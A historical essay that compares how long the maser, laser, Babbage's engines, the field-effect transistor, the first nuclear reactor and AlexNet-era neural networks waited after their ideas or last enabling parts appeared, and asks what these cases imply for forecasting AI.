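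Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, had designed radar bombing systems during the war and was leading a Navy committee on millimeter waves. On 26 April 1951, before a meeting in Washington, he sat on a park bench and went over why every scheme for generating them had failed. He had considered using molecules, which are small enough to handle short waves, but they emitted too little energy. He knew about feedback from his radar work, and he knew that Edward Purcell and Robert Pound at Harvard had recently produced a population inversion in a crystal. He realized that he could send excited molecules through a resonant cavity, a metal chamber sized so that waves of one length reflect back and forth and reinforce each other.

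Herbert Zeiger, a postdoctoral fellow, and James Gordon, a graduate student, worked on the maser with Charles Townes. They used an uneven electric field to push ground-state ammonia molecules out of a beam, which left mostly excited ones to enter the cavity. Gordon showed amplification at the end of 1953. By April 1954 the maser was oscillating by itself, producing about 10 nanowatts.

### Physicists, engineers and surplus radar

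The maser came 37 years after Einstein predicted stimulated emission. Before the Second World War, physicists knew about stimulated emission and engineers knew about feedback, but very few people knew both well enough to connect them. The historian Joan Bromberg, in Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light*, attributes the change to the war, which forced physicists to learn the tools of electrical engineering.

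The other people who came close fit this explanation. Joseph Weber had worked on countering enemy radar as a Navy engineer before he returned to university in 1948. When he learned about stimulated emission in a quantum mechanics course, he saw at once that it could amplify microwaves. But he wanted only an amplifier, not a generator, so he saw no need to trap the waves and reuse them. He calculated that the effect would be minimal and dropped the idea. In Moscow, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, A. M. Prokhorov and N. G. Basov had similar ideas and built a maser in 1955.

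Siegman (2006), in *Einstein, masers, and lasers*, suggests that the gap was even wider in Einstein's time. He asks whether any physicist in 1916 would have been familiar with an amplifier that makes a faithful, stronger copy of a wave, let alone with feedback. Most radio transmitters then used sparks, and engineers had only begun to explore the vacuum tube. It would therefore be unfair to count all 37 years as a failure to combine existing parts. Feedback became common in radio during the next decade, so a fairer starting point is around 1930.

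In *The first laser*, Townes asks why nobody invented the laser by 1930, when at least some people understood all the necessary physics. At least one person, the Russian physicist Valentin Fabrikant, had part of the idea in 1939, when he proposed amplifying light by stimulated emission, but he did not pursue it at the time.

A shortage of research jobs may also have contributed to the delay. Townes recalled that in the 1930s very good physicists from his university took jobs in high schools, junior colleges and oil fields because there were no research posts. After the war the government paid for laboratories, and the same people became professors. On this account, too few physicists had the time and equipment to follow up an odd idea. This doesn't contradict Bromberg, since the war both created research jobs and taught physicists electronics, but it makes it harder to say how much of the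 delay came from the separation of the two fields.

The war also produced new equipment, so the maser may have depended on new parts after all. Whinnery, in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers*, says it needed the microwave sources, detectors and waveguides (pipes that carry microwaves) that engineers had developed for radar. Townes's choices support this. He first planned to use a heavier form of ammonia that would give waves of half a millimeter, but his colleagues calculated that a cavity for such short waves would lose too much energy. He switched to ordinary ammonia at 1.25 cm, partly because he could buy equipment for that wavelength. In remarks published by Nokia, he recalled that his group already had the cavities, waveguides and techniques. The switch meant giving up his original purpose, since good generators of 1.25 cm waves were already on sale.

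If wartime microwave equipment was the last part the maser needed, the gap before its invention was only about nine years, from 1945 to 1954. Counting from Purcell and Pound's inversion would shorten the gap to about four years. But Townes did not use their method, so he did not need their experiment as a part, though it gave him confidence that an inversion was possible.

The laser is better evidence than the maser for a missing idea because it uses light and needs no microwave equipment. Whinnery thinks 1930s technology was good enough to build some kinds of laser, such as the helium-neon laser, a glass tube of gas with mirrors and an electric discharge. The American Institute of Physics agrees that scientists could have built a laser in that decade, but says they had no incentive to combine their optical techniques with the theory. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in May 1960, so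 the wait was about 20 to 30 years.

Part of this wait came from a mistaken assumption. Radio engineers had always moved to shorter wavelengths one step at a time, each harder than the last, and most physicists expected that to continue. In 1957 Townes wrote an equation for the population inversion a maser would need and found that, under suitable conditions, the requirement hardly depended on wavelength. He could therefore skip the difficult region beyond microwaves and go straight to light. He and Arthur Schawlow published a design the next year.

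Building a laser in 1930 would still not have been easy. After the design appeared, teams at half a dozen laboratories tried to build one, and most had trouble. The potassium gas in Townes's apparatus attacked the seals and darkened the glass. A team at Westinghouse could not get enough energy into a ruby with a tungsten lamp. The helium-neon laser did not work until December 1960, two years after publication, at one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. Whinnery cautions that the devices that now seem simple became so only after people had developed a good deal of technique. A laser in the 1930s looks possible, but a small and poorly funded team would probably have needed several years to build one after somebody had the idea.

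### Babbage's engines

Marginal Revolution calls Babbage's Analytical Engine a classic example of an idea ahead of its time. The usual explanation is that Victorian workshops could not make its parts precisely enough. To test this explanation, we have to distinguish the Analytical Engine from the simpler machines Babbage designed before and after it.

Babbage, an English mathematician, began in 1821 with a machine for calculating and printing mathematical tables. Sailors and engineers relied on these tables, which contained many mistakes because people calculated and typeset them by hand. The machine, called the Difference Engine, would use only addition. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 differ by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and each difference is 2 larger than the one before. Adding 2 to 11 gives the next difference, 13, and adding 13 to 36 gives the next square, 49. The same method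 works for more complicated formulas if the machine tracks more columns of differences.

The Analytical Engine, which Babbage started to design in 1834, was far more general. The design had a "store" for numbers and a separate "mill" that did arithmetic with them. The operator would program the machine with punched cards, and its next step could depend on the result of an earlier one. These are basic features of a modern computer. Even the smallest version would have held 100 numbers and been the size of a locomotive. Babbage kept changing the design until he died in 1871, and he built only fragments of it.

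In 1985 the Science Museum in London began building Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage had designed between 1847 and 1849, after his main work on the Analytical Engine. The calculating section and the printer each have about 4,000 parts. According to the Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2*, the museum completed the main part in June 1991 and added the printer in 2002. The engine works and calculates to 31 digits.

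The museum's team measured surviving parts made by Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, and found that he could repeat a part to within about 0.0015 inches. They made their own parts no more precisely than that, and matched their metals to those of the time. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that precision did not limit Babbage, and that politics, economics and personalities contributed as much to his failure as technology did.

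That conclusion is sound as far as precision goes, but the team worked in ways Babbage could not have. Swade (1999), in *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, a talk by the curator who led the project, explains that they used computer-controlled machine tools and 46 specialized subcontractors, who made 4,000 parts in six months. Clement had taken about ten years to make 11,000, so the subcontractors were about seven times as fast. Babbage could not have spread the work this way because there were no common standards. Two lathes in the same workshop could cut different screw threads, so a nut from one might not fit a bolt from the other.

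Standardized manufacturing may therefore have been a missing part. Babbage could have had every component made accurately enough, but only slowly, by one firm and at great cost. Money and technology are harder to separate than the museum's conclusion implies, because better manufacturing would have made the engine cheaper.

Babbage's management was also poor. *The building of a time machine* (Swade, 2000) recounts that the government gave him about £17,500 for his first Difference Engine, with no budget or completion date. By 1833, when Babbage fell out with Clement over the cost of moving the workshop, they had made about half of the engine's 25,000 parts. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, advised the government that the engines were useless. Other experts asked why anyone needed 30 or 50 digits when instruments could measure only three or four. Babbage had also published a savage attack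 on the leaders of the Royal Society, whose support he needed.

The museum had similar troubles with a simpler project. It expected to finish a small test piece in one year, but it took four. IBM agreed to pay for the engine and then withdrew. Tech Monitor put the project's cost at £750,000 in 1991, before the printer was built. The drawings also contained serious mistakes. In one, the wheels turned the wrong way for the carrying mechanism to work, so the team had to rearrange the design. Swade thinks Babbage would have met the same problems if he had taken his drawings to a workshop, so both he and his sponsor would have needed patience.

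There is good evidence that people could build a difference engine in Babbage's lifetime. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who had read about his work, completed a working one in 1853, though it was smaller and less precise than his designs.

None of this settles whether anyone could have built the Analytical Engine. Difference Engine No. 2 holds eight numbers at a time, and a person can turn it with a crank. Swade says that nobody could have turned even the smallest Analytical Engine by hand. A larger machine also has more places to jam, and Difference Engine No. 2 was already so hard to debug that the engineers had to probe it with a screwdriver to find where it had jammed.

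Plan 28 is a British project to build Babbage's Analytical Engine. Its *Analytical Engine Project Report* (2025) describes Tim Robinson's analysis of Babbage's drawings, which took about ten years and runs to more than 150,000 words. One reason for the analysis was to decide which version of the engine to build. *Building the World's First Computer* (Shustek, 2024) reports the project's estimate that construction would take 15 to 20 years and cost $20 million to $40 million. Shustek counts about 30 designs and has proposed building a simplified machine first. So although Babbage had solved most of the principles, he lacked the means to build the engine and never settled on a single complete design that a workshop could have followed.

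### Lilienfeld's transistor

The field-effect transistor is a clearer case of a missing part because we know fairly exactly what was wrong. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on one in Canada in 1925 and in the United States the next year. He proposed passing a current through a thin film of copper sulfide, a semiconductor (a material that conducts better than glass but worse than metal). A nearby metal electrode, now called the gate, would control the current without touching the film. In a later patent, he insulated the gate from the film with a layer of aluminum oxide.

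Lilienfeld's principle is correct. A positive voltage on the gate attracts electrons to the semiconductor's surface, and a negative voltage drives them away. If the electrons can move, this changes how well the film conducts, so a small signal on the gate can control a larger current. Oskar Heil, a German engineer, patented a similar device in Britain in 1935. Lilienfeld published no measurements from a working transistor, and nobody made a useful one from either man's patents.

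With 10 volts on the gate and a good insulator a ten-thousandth of a millimeter thick, the gate attracts about 2 × 10¹² electrons to each square centimeter of semiconductor. An impure semiconductor film of the same thickness might already contain 10¹⁵ mobile charges per square centimeter, so the gate would change the current by only about 0.2 percent. A purified film might contain only 10¹⁰, and the gate could multiply that number by about 200.

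Purity alone was not enough. An atom inside a crystal has neighbors on every side, but an atom at the surface has an unused bond that can trap an electron. Physicists call these traps surface states. A square centimeter of surface has about 10¹⁵ atoms. If just one in 500 of those atoms captures an electron, the surface states hold all 2 × 10¹² electrons that the gate attracts, and none are left to carry current.

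William Shockley ran into this problem at Bell Laboratories in 1945, when he designed a field-effect amplifier using purer semiconductors and the effect was more than a thousand times weaker than he had calculated. The next year his colleague John Bardeen proposed surface states as the explanation. While investigating them, Bardeen and Walter Brattain invented a different transistor in December 1947. It injected charge into the semiconductor through a metal point, so it did not need to control the surface from outside. Whinnery notes that Bardeen and Brattain used purified materials that others had developed for wartime microwave detectors, so radar supplied parts for the transistor as well as for the maser.

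The surface problem remained until Bell Laboratories learned to cover silicon with its own oxide. In 1955 Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick accidentally grew a glassy layer on silicon in a hot furnace. Mohamed Atalla's group then found that a clean, carefully grown layer ties up most of the unused bonds. A good modern layer leaves about one trap for every 100,000 surface atoms, or 10¹⁰ per square centimeter, far fewer than the number of electrons the gate attracts. The oxide is an excellent insulator, so it could replace Lilienfeld's aluminum oxide. Atalla and Dawon Kahng used it to build a working field-effect transistor, which they announced in 1960.

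Sodium and other contaminants in the oxide made the early transistors drift, however, and companies did not sell them until 1964. The working device used the same principle Lilienfeld had patented about 35 years earlier. In the meantime, his patents had mattered mainly to lawyers, who found that they limited what Bell Laboratories could claim as new.

### Telling a missing idea from a missing part

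The waiting-time test does not record how long an idea has existed, so the table adds that figure.

| Invention | Idea | Gating part | Working device | Years from part to device | Years from idea to device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maser | 1951 | Wartime microwave equipment, about 1945 | 1954 | About 9 | 3 |
| Field-effect transistor | 1925 | Oxide-covered silicon, late 1950s | 1960 | 1 to 3 | 35 |
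| Analytical Engine | 1834 | Unknown | None | Unknown | More than 190 so far |

The field-effect transistor was prompt and the maser a little slow by the usual test, but the last column reverses the order. A small university group needed three years to make the maser work once Townes had the idea, while Lilienfeld's design could not have worked without a better surface, however much effort went into it. The Analytical Engine doesn't fit either pattern, because money, management, manufacturing methods and an unfinished design held it back.

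These situations would have been hard to tell apart at the time. To a physicist in 1935, stimulated emission and Lilienfeld's patents would both have looked like correct principles with no practical use. Townes's memoir, reviewed in Physics World's *Reflections on the life of a laser pioneer*, describes established scientists who thought a maser was impossible. Lilienfeld had the opposite problem, because physicists in 1925 had no theory of semiconductors that could explain why his design would fail. Neural networks also had to wait for better hardware, and their supporters could not prove beforehand that hardware was the problem.

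Weber calculated that his amplifier would be too weak, and Shockley found by measurement that his was too. Radio engineers had used a solution to Weber's problem for decades, but he gave up without seeing that he needed it. Although no solution to Shockley's problem existed in 1945, his group kept asking why the effect was so small and identified the missing part by comparing the measurement with the calculation. Bell Laboratories took more than ten years to make that part.

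## The nuclear chain reaction

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to release energy from atoms on a large scale, but it needed an element with a property that nobody had observed. Chemists in Berlin discovered the missing effect, nuclear fission, in December 1938. On 2 December 1942 a team led by the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. The idea, the phenomenon and the last material needed for the reactor arrived years apart, so we can see how much each one delayed it.

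### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had shown that an atom's mass is concentrated in a tiny nucleus, spoke in Leicester about turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal *Nature*, records his warning that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine".

Rutherford was right about the method then in use. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently split lithium by firing protons at it. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes *The Times* of 12 September, in which Rutherford called the process "very poor and inefficient". The post also describes the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might work better and played this down because he feared a new weapon. Jenkin's view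 is hard to verify. A biography published in 1939 reports him saying that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially useful, which is a much broader claim than one about protons.

Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons. Szilard, a refugee in London, read about Rutherford's speech in the newspaper. As he later told it, he was crossing a street when he realized that if some element split on absorbing one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. *Anniversary*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, dates this to 12 September, the day after the speech. Szilard himself, decades later, put it around the autumn of 1933, so the famous one-day gap may have been several weeks.

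### An idea without an element

Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. He described how to carry off the heat and drive a turbine with it, but could not name a fuel that would work. One of his examples relied on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. In October 1935 the War Office replied that it saw no reason to keep the document secret.

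Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to fall apart and release a neutron, but the published mass of helium was wrong and beryllium turned out to be stable. He then wanted to test all 92 known elements, which he thought would cost about £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed.

Szilard's reminiscences, in *The Intellectual Migration*, describe how he gave up. He had suspected that neutrons were splitting indium, but his experiments in 1938 showed that they were not. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January from the physicist Eugene Wigner and cancelled his withdrawal by telegram. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department page, quotes him writing at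 the time that the discovery revived "all the hopes and fears" he had felt in 1934 and 1935.

Szilard still had to find out whether splitting uranium released neutrons. He borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium to make a neutron source. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons after one afternoon's work at Columbia University. Fermi, who had put the chance of this at about 10 percent, confirmed it with a different experiment. A French group that included Frédéric Joliot published the same result first and pointed out that it might lead to a chain reaction.

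Szilard had kept his idea of a chain reaction secret, yet Fermi thought of it independently within weeks of hearing about fission. This is good evidence that lack of the idea did not delay the reactor. Once nuclear physicists knew about fission, the next step was fairly obvious to them.

With £2,000 and some luck, somebody might have recognized fission several years before its discovery in 1938. Szilard wanted to test 92 elements, including uranium, and Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split some of it without realizing it. The necessary tools existed, but few people had a reason to look for the effect, and those who produced it misread their results.

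### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, *k*, determines whether a chain reaction keeps going. It is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, but some escape from the reactor, and others are absorbed, either by uranium that doesn't split or by the surrounding material.

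If a reactor starts with *N* fissions, there are *N* × *kⁿ* of them after *n* generations. Starting from 1,000:

| Generations | *k* = 0.99 | *k* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 904 | 1,105 |
| 100 | 366 | 2,705 |
| 500 | 7 | about 145,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | about 21 million |

The two columns differ by only 2 percent after one generation, but one reaction dies out and the other grows until something stops it. This is why people also cite the reactor as an example of sudden change. The maser has a similar threshold.

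A reaction below the threshold is still useful to experimenters. When *k* is less than 1, a single fission leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), fissions, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Physicists could therefore put a neutron source into an assembly that could not sustain a chain reaction by itself, count the neutrons and work out how close it was to the threshold.

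### Why uranium needed graphite

Natural uranium barely works as a fuel. Reed (2020) explains in *Piles of piles* that only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which tends to capture the fast neutrons that fission releases. Slow neutrons work much better, because a uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times as likely to split when it meets one as a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture it. Uranium-238 nuclei outnumber uranium-235 nuclei by about 140 to 1, so a slow neutron is roughly 1.4 times as likely to cause a fission as to be captured by uranium-238.

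To slow the neutrons, physicists spread lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material whose atoms take energy from neutrons in collisions without absorbing many of them. Szilard and Fermi first tried water. In mid-1939 the physicist George Placzek showed them that water absorbed too many neutrons, and that using less of it would cause more neutrons to be lost in the uranium. In July Szilard's calculations made graphite, a form of carbon, look promising.

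Fermi's group raised *k* through a series of test assemblies, called piles, with improvements that required no new principle. One pile, which they reported in March 1942, used uranium oxide packed in iron cans and had a *k* of about 0.87. Replacing the cans with pressed lumps of oxide, heated to drive off moisture, raised *k* to 0.918. Purer graphite brought it to 0.995 in May, and purer uranium oxide took it above 1 for the first time that summer. Reed gives about 1.014 for one of the summer piles, while *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) gives 1.04 for August.

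These figures describe an imaginary pile of infinite size, which no neutron could escape. In a small pile with a *k* of 1.04 on this measure, the chain reaction would still die out, because too many neutrons leak through the surface. A larger pile has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Builders could therefore make up for mediocre materials with a larger pile, much as the Wrights made up for a poor engine with better propellers. This was possible only if *k* was above 1, so with a *k* of 0.995 no pile would have been big enough.

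### Boron

The main impurity to remove from graphite was boron. A boron atom is about 200,000 times as likely as a carbon atom to capture a slow neutron, based on the values used in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024). One boron atom per million therefore raises graphite's absorption by about a fifth. The table gives the paper's corrected figures for four wartime graphites. Each figure is the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities in that graphite.

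| Graphite | Equivalent boron, parts per million by weight | Absorption (pure carbon = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| AGX, an ordinary American grade | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Speer, from purer coke | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| AGOT, from the same coke in a hotter furnace | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Such small amounts were hard even to detect. In January 1941 Fermi burned some graphite and measured how many neutrons the ash absorbed, which was less than half as many as he expected. Szilard correctly suspected that boron was escaping during the burning, but a physicist at the National Carbon Company disagreed. The company also told Szilard that making graphite without boron would take more research than it wanted to do.

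The solution came from a smaller firm, the Speer Carbon Company. While trying to make electrodes that conducted better, it had noticed that coke from the nearby Kendall refinery in Pennsylvania was unusually pure. Two physicists visited Speer in the winter of 1941–42 and arranged for the batch that took *k* to 0.995. The government then gave graphite for the project its highest wartime priority. National Carbon used the Kendall coke and raised its furnaces from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C, which drove off other impurities but not boron. Park and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the improvement to the coke and one-third to the hotter furnace.

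Germany had physicists who understood fission and chain reactions, and it built about 20 piles by the end of the war, but none sustained a reaction. One common explanation, which Reed repeats, is that Walther Bothe mistakenly concluded from measurements in January 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. If this is right, German physicists mainly lacked a piece of knowledge about graphite.

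Park and colleagues have the better evidence that Germany lacked sufficiently pure graphite. Bothe's figure was about a fifth too high, but the Americans used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons and made a similar error. When Park and colleagues simulated graphite with the impurities that another German physicist had found, the result matched Bothe's corrected measurement to within 1 percent. His graphite was much worse than any Fermi used. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry needed all the coke it could get.

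Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, could also serve as a moderator in place of pure graphite. The Germans turned to it, and a Canadian reactor used it in 1945. But heavy water was scarce too, so both routes depended on a material that was hard to obtain.

### The Chicago pile

Fermi's team began building Chicago Pile No. 1 in a squash court at the University of Chicago on 16 November 1942, working day and night in two shifts. By Reed's figures, it contained 385.5 tons of graphite, about 40 tons of uranium oxide and just over 6 tons of uranium metal. The graphite came in roughly 40,000 bricks of about 20 pounds each, so Reed's tons must be American tons of 2,000 pounds. That is about 350 tonnes of graphite and 42 tonnes of uranium fuel. *The atomic bomb* (2026) gives the same amount of uranium but about 330 tonnes of graphite.

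Every day the team took out the control rods, which contained neutron-absorbing cadmium, and counted neutrons. Fermi plotted a quantity that would fall to zero when the pile could sustain a chain reaction. He predicted that this would happen at the 56th layer, and the team added a 57th. At 3:36 p.m. on 2 December the reaction became self-sustaining. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes at a power of about half a watt.

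The American Nuclear Society article's statement that Szilard's concept "worked the first time it was tried" is true only if we ignore the tests. Reed counts about 90 piles in six countries between 1939 and 1946, including more than two dozen that Fermi's group built in 1942 before the Chicago reactor ran. Szilard had also tried beryllium and indium before that, without success.

### How long the reactor waited

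| Starting point | Date | Time until the reactor ran |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea | September 1933 | 9 years |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 4 years |
| Evidence that fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | 3 years 9 months |
| Uranium oxide pure enough for *k* above 1 | Summer 1942 | A few months |
| Final shipment of AGOT graphite | 2 December 1942 | None |

Park and colleagues date the final shipment to the day of the experiment, although Reed says the team laid the last layer the night before. Either way, the wait after the last material arrived was very short. But the last two rows have the same weakness as the Wrights' rudder, because people supplied those materials specifically for the reactor. Fission is the better starting point, and the four-year wait from there is short on Crawford's scale.

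More money might have shortened those four years. The American government gave $6,000 for materials in late 1939, and its contracts for fission and related research came to only about $300,000 between the autumn of 1940 and the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that the cost of any advance falls exponentially, so that the advance goes from impossible to inevitable, and that the bomb project started just as a bomb was becoming possible. This describes graphite and uranium fairly well, since manufacturers could purify them once somebody paid, but not the discovery of fission, which surprised even the people looking for something like it.

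Before 1938, Szilard, like Lilienfeld, had patented a device that nobody could yet build. Lilienfeld's transistor needed a better version of a known material, but Szilard's chain reaction needed an effect that might not have existed. If fission had released too few neutrons, the chain reaction would have been impossible.

### Stuart Russell's warning

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, used the example of Rutherford and Szilard to warn against confident claims that something cannot be done. Rodney Brooks had suggested that centuries might pass between such a claim and the insight that overturns it. Russell replied that it may sometimes be only hours, but added that this did not prove AI would be the end of the world.

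Other writers have used the story similarly. An article in UnHerd asks what an educated layperson in the 1930s should have believed when Rutherford dismissed atomic power and another eminent scientist, Frederick Soddy, took it seriously. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of AI, also begins with Szilard crossing the street.

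Szilard's story is poor evidence that a single idea can produce a powerful technology overnight. He spent five years looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction and failed to find one, and the first reactor ran nine years after his idea. Even after the discovery of fission, building the reactor took four years, a large government project and hundreds of tons of very pure material.

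Russell can accept all of this, because his warning is about how sure experts should be. Rutherford had good reasons for saying that protons would not give useful power, but those reasons gave him little evidence about neutrons. Similarly, an AI researcher who shows that one method has reached its limit has not shown that every method will fail.

The story is much less useful for estimating dates. Anyone using it has to decide whether AI today resembles nuclear physics in 1933, when there was an idea but no known way to make it work, or in 1939, when the main effect was known and mostly engineering remained. The 1933 comparison gives no date, because nobody then could have known when fission would be discovered or whether it existed. Even Szilard, who had been looking for such an effect for five years, gave up in the same month that Hahn and Strassmann found it.

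## Neural networks

The neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by such a wide margin that almost everyone in the field switched to its methods within two years. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto, mostly from methods more than twenty years old. AI's own history can therefore serve as a case for the waiting-time test, from AlexNet to the Transformer (the 2017 design behind today's chatbots) and the reasoning models that companies have trained since 2024.

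### The parts of AlexNet

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units. Each unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. To train the network, a program shows it an example, measures the error in its answer and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

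Backpropagation finds those directions quickly. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. For example, if a small increase in a weight raises a unit's output by 0.2 times as much, and a small increase in that output raises the error by 0.5 times as much, then increasing the weight raises the error by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 times as much.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small sets of weights across the whole image, so what it learns about edges in one corner applies everywhere. It ran on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw video game graphics by doing many simple calculations at once. The contest used about 1.2 million labeled images from the ImageNet collection, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes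 that AlexNet cut the error rate from 25 to 16 percent.

Most of the dates below come from Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

| Part | Available from |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation as a widely known method | 1986 |
| Convolutional networks | About 1989 |
| CUDA, software for using GPUs for work other than graphics | 2006 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| Newer training methods | About 2010 to 2012 |

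Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks at Bell Laboratories, and by the late 1990s a system built on them read 10 to 20 percent of bank checks in the United States. AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks, but it had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in a network he described in 1998.

The images depended on recent inventions too. Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton calculated that choosing and labeling them would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cut the time to two years. ImageNet attracted little attention when the group published it in 2009. The contest's winners in 2010 and 2011 did not use neural networks.

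AlexNet came three years after ImageNet, six after CUDA and 26 after backpropagation. Counting from the newer training methods would make the wait shorter still, but the Toronto group developed some of those itself, so they are a weak starting point for the same reason the Wrights' rudder is. Other groups were also close. LeCun notes that researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and the Swiss institute IDSIA had already run convolutional networks on GPUs, and in 2011 the IDSIA group won several contests that used small images.

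### AlexNet on a 1987 workstation

We can check how much the hardware mattered by asking how long an older computer would have needed. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* counts the operations in AlexNet's training:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷

The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations, and the factor of 3 because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The rounded inputs multiply to slightly more than OpenAI's total. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gets 6.5 × 10¹⁷ by assuming a billion multiply-adds per image. OpenAI aims to be right to within a factor of two or three, so the two estimates agree well enough.

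LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network trained for three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The workstation cost $39,900 with eight megabytes of memory, according to Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987). It performed 1.1 million operations a second in a benchmark by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, quoted in Reiter's *Sun 3 vs uVAXII floating point speed* (1988). At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken about 13,500 years.

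The benchmark measures only how fast a computer solves linear equations, and a carefully tuned program would have run faster. But even a program ten times faster would have taken 1,350 years. Memory was another obstacle, since 60 million weights at four bytes each take up 240 megabytes, thirty times what the workstation had. Sharing the work among 13,500 workstations for a year would have cost about $540 million, assuming they could have been connected.

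The answer is different for a supercomputer. The table adds two supercomputers listed in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993), and the 10 million operations a second that LeCun considers typical of 1990s workstations.

| Machine | Million operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 workstation, 1987 | 1.1 | About 13,500 years |
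| Typical research workstation, 1990s | 10 | About 1,500 years |
| Cray Y-MP with eight processors | 2,144 | About 7 years |
| NEC SX-3/44R, listed in 1993 | 15,120 | About 1 year |
| AlexNet's two GPUs, 2012 | About 1,000,000 | 5 to 6 days |

In 1993, one of the fastest computers in the world could perhaps have trained AlexNet in a year, if somebody had supplied the images and known exactly what to run. But researchers have to try many versions of a network, and nobody would have given them a supercomputer for a year per attempt. The same problem limited McCarthy's reply to Moravec.

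It is less clear that AlexNet needed GPUs in particular. Understanding AI says that GPUs made training hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor, which implies that training would have taken well over a year without them. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning puts the time on an ordinary processor at "well over a month", and its figures for peak speed imply about three months. If the textbook is right, a patient team could have trained AlexNet without GPUs in 2012.

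### Simple ideas that took decades

The case that breakthroughs need new ideas, and not only new combinations of existing parts, rests on the small changes that made backpropagation work in networks with many layers. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes three of these changes, all of which sound trivial now.

One trick is to scale down the random weights with which training starts. Suppose each unit has 1,000 inputs and the weights have a typical size of 1. Random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms, so each layer makes the numbers about 32 times larger, and ten layers make them 10¹⁵ times larger. Dividing the starting weights by 32 prevents this. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, nobody thought of this trick until six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943.

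Another is the function that each unit applies to its total. Researchers long preferred the sigmoid, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than ¼. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at every layer, so the signal used to adjust a weight can be a million times weaker after ten layers. The rectified linear unit replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope is 1 for every positive total, so multiplying by it does not weaken the signal.

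*If Anyone Builds It* traces the last example, taking larger steps when small signals keep pointing the same way, to Hinton in 2012. The website uses these examples to argue that people should not count on finding simple solutions to AI's dangers in time.

LeCun attributes many of the same delays to hardware. He writes that until the 1980s, researchers used units that output only one of two values because this avoided multiplication, which took a lot of computing time. Backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly. These became practical when workstations approached a million multiply-adds a second; the Sun-4/260 reached about half that. By his account, even backpropagation depended on a new part, faster computers, although its mathematics is much older.

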